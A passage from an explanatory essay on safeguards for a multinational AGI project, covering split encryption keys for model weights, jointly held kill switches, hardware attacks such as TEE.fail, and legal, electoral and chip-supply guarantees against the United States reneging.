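MacAskill's joint project would back up its votes with physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Its computers would be spread across the founding countries, the leaders of all those countries would have kill switches, and control of the encrypted weights would be divided.

For the weights, Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is simply a very large number, and divides the key instead of the enormous file. In the simplest version, any two pieces recover the key. If the key is 7, the project can draw a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. It then tells one country that the line is at 10 after one step, and another that it is at 13 after two. Together they can draw the line and trace it back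 to 7, but either country alone knows one point, through which lines from every possible starting number could pass. To require six pieces, the project replaces the line with a curve that only six points can fix. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which five pieces reveal nothing about the key.)

With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, six must agree to decrypt the weights, the same number as for a major decision. The rule treats all founders alike, so six partners could decrypt them without the United States. The US government would probably insist on changing that.

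MacAskill does not say how many leaders would have to act together to use the kill switches. In one possible design, each data centre would run only while it kept receiving fresh signals from enough founders, so nobody could defeat the switch by blocking a "stop" command. If a data centre needed signals from four of the nine founders, any six could stop it by withholding theirs, because only three would be left.

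The table shows how well different rules would work if the United States broke the agreement and kept sending its own signal. It assumes that each of the eight partners decides independently whether to go silent.

| Signals needed to keep running | Silent founders needed to stop it | Chance of stopping it if each partner is 60% likely to go silent | If each is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 6 | 32% | 80% |
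| 6 of 9 | 4 | 83% | 99% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The four-signal rule has a gap, because the United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights but only three to keep the computers running afterwards. Requiring six signals would close it. Requiring all nine would give the strongest protection against the United States, but it would let one aggrieved prime minister, or a hacker who broke into one government's system, shut everything down. The chances of stopping a defection are probably lower than those in the table, because several partners rely on American military protection and the same pressure could make them all give way.

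A kill switch also becomes harder to use as people come to depend on the AI. Shutting it down in the first year might delay some research, but doing so ten years later might close the partners' own hospitals. A switch that stopped training but left everyday services running would be a more believable threat.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might never accept such a switch, and Congress's anger in 1947 suggests that he is right to worry. He mentions a milder idea from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their investment, the eight partners would have 22% of them. Training runs usually grow fourfold each year, and at that rate losing those chips would set the project back by about two months. If the partners owned half the chips, losing them would set it back by about six months.

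### Once the weights are running

The divided key protects the weights only until the founders use it. To run the AI, the chips must work with decrypted weights, since methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. If the data centre is in Virginia, American soldiers can enter it. If the US government copied the decrypted weights, it could move them to ordinary chips with no kill switch, and the United States has most of the world's AI chips. The other founders could then refuse to decrypt the next model, but the United States might use the stolen one to build its own.

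Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can keep a model encrypted until it is inside protected hardware and let a distant user verify which software they are running. This works fairly well against hackers attacking over the internet but is much weaker against someone with physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and used the keys to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. A host government would have far more money and could take the machines apart.

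Hardware for these locks was therefore immature in 2026. The parts exist separately. Secret sharing is decades old, and companies already sell chips with protected memory. But no government has announced a frontier data centre that several countries can jointly switch off. Hastings-Woodhouse lists chips with built-in controls as something a national project should explore, not something it could buy. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that countries need an "off-switch" for advanced AI but still had to build the technical, legal and institutional means to use one. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a system, likewise reports in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments have no infrastructure for shutting down several companies' AI at once.

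Imperfect locks on the chips could still be useful if foreign inspectors worked in the building. The inspectors could not stop soldiers, but they could raise the alarm before anyone had time to take the chips apart, so a government would have to break the agreement openly. The partners could then stop sending the signals that unlock the chips, and could keep control of the data centres on their own territory.

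### Shareholders, chips, elections and courts

Other guarantees would rely on the leading nation's interests and laws. Under Bostrom's plan for a company with shareholders around the world, the host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty. Bostrom suggests that, as a last resort, they could seize the company's data centres on their soil.

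Lawsuits would protect foreigners' money better than their influence. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and courts have applied that rule to foreign owners. But a shareholder who was paid a fair price would still lose any say over AGI. Courts would also have to follow any law Congress passed, even one that contradicted an earlier treaty, so a promise the Senate had ratified could still end the way Britain's did.

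Elections help least with promises to foreigners, who cannot vote. American voters have little reason to punish a government that keeps more of AGI's profits at home, and each election may bring in a president who dislikes the deal. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. If each of four successive administrations had a 20% chance of abandoning an AI agreement, the agreement would have a 41% chance of surviving all four. Elections are more useful against a coup, provided the plotters cannot cancel or rig them.

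Control of the chip supply is probably the strongest of these guarantees, because the leading nation would still need chips after it had AGI. If its stock of chips was due to grow to 2.5 times its size in a year and the partners stopped deliveries for that year, it would end the year with 40% of the compute it had planned on. The threat of this might be enough to make it keep its promises for some years, but would weaken once its AI could help build a complete chip industry at home. Britain's uranium also gave it a strong position for a while, and it traded most of that position away for a limited exchange of information.

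The partners could also insist on receiving more of the benefits before AGI arrives. The leading nation might deliver chips every year, or pay into a fund it could not withdraw from. The leader would then spend more while its success was still uncertain, and some of the chips might help a competitor. But the partners would rely less on its promises. In 1945, for example, Britain would have been better off with the reactor designs than with a promise of "full and effective cooperation".
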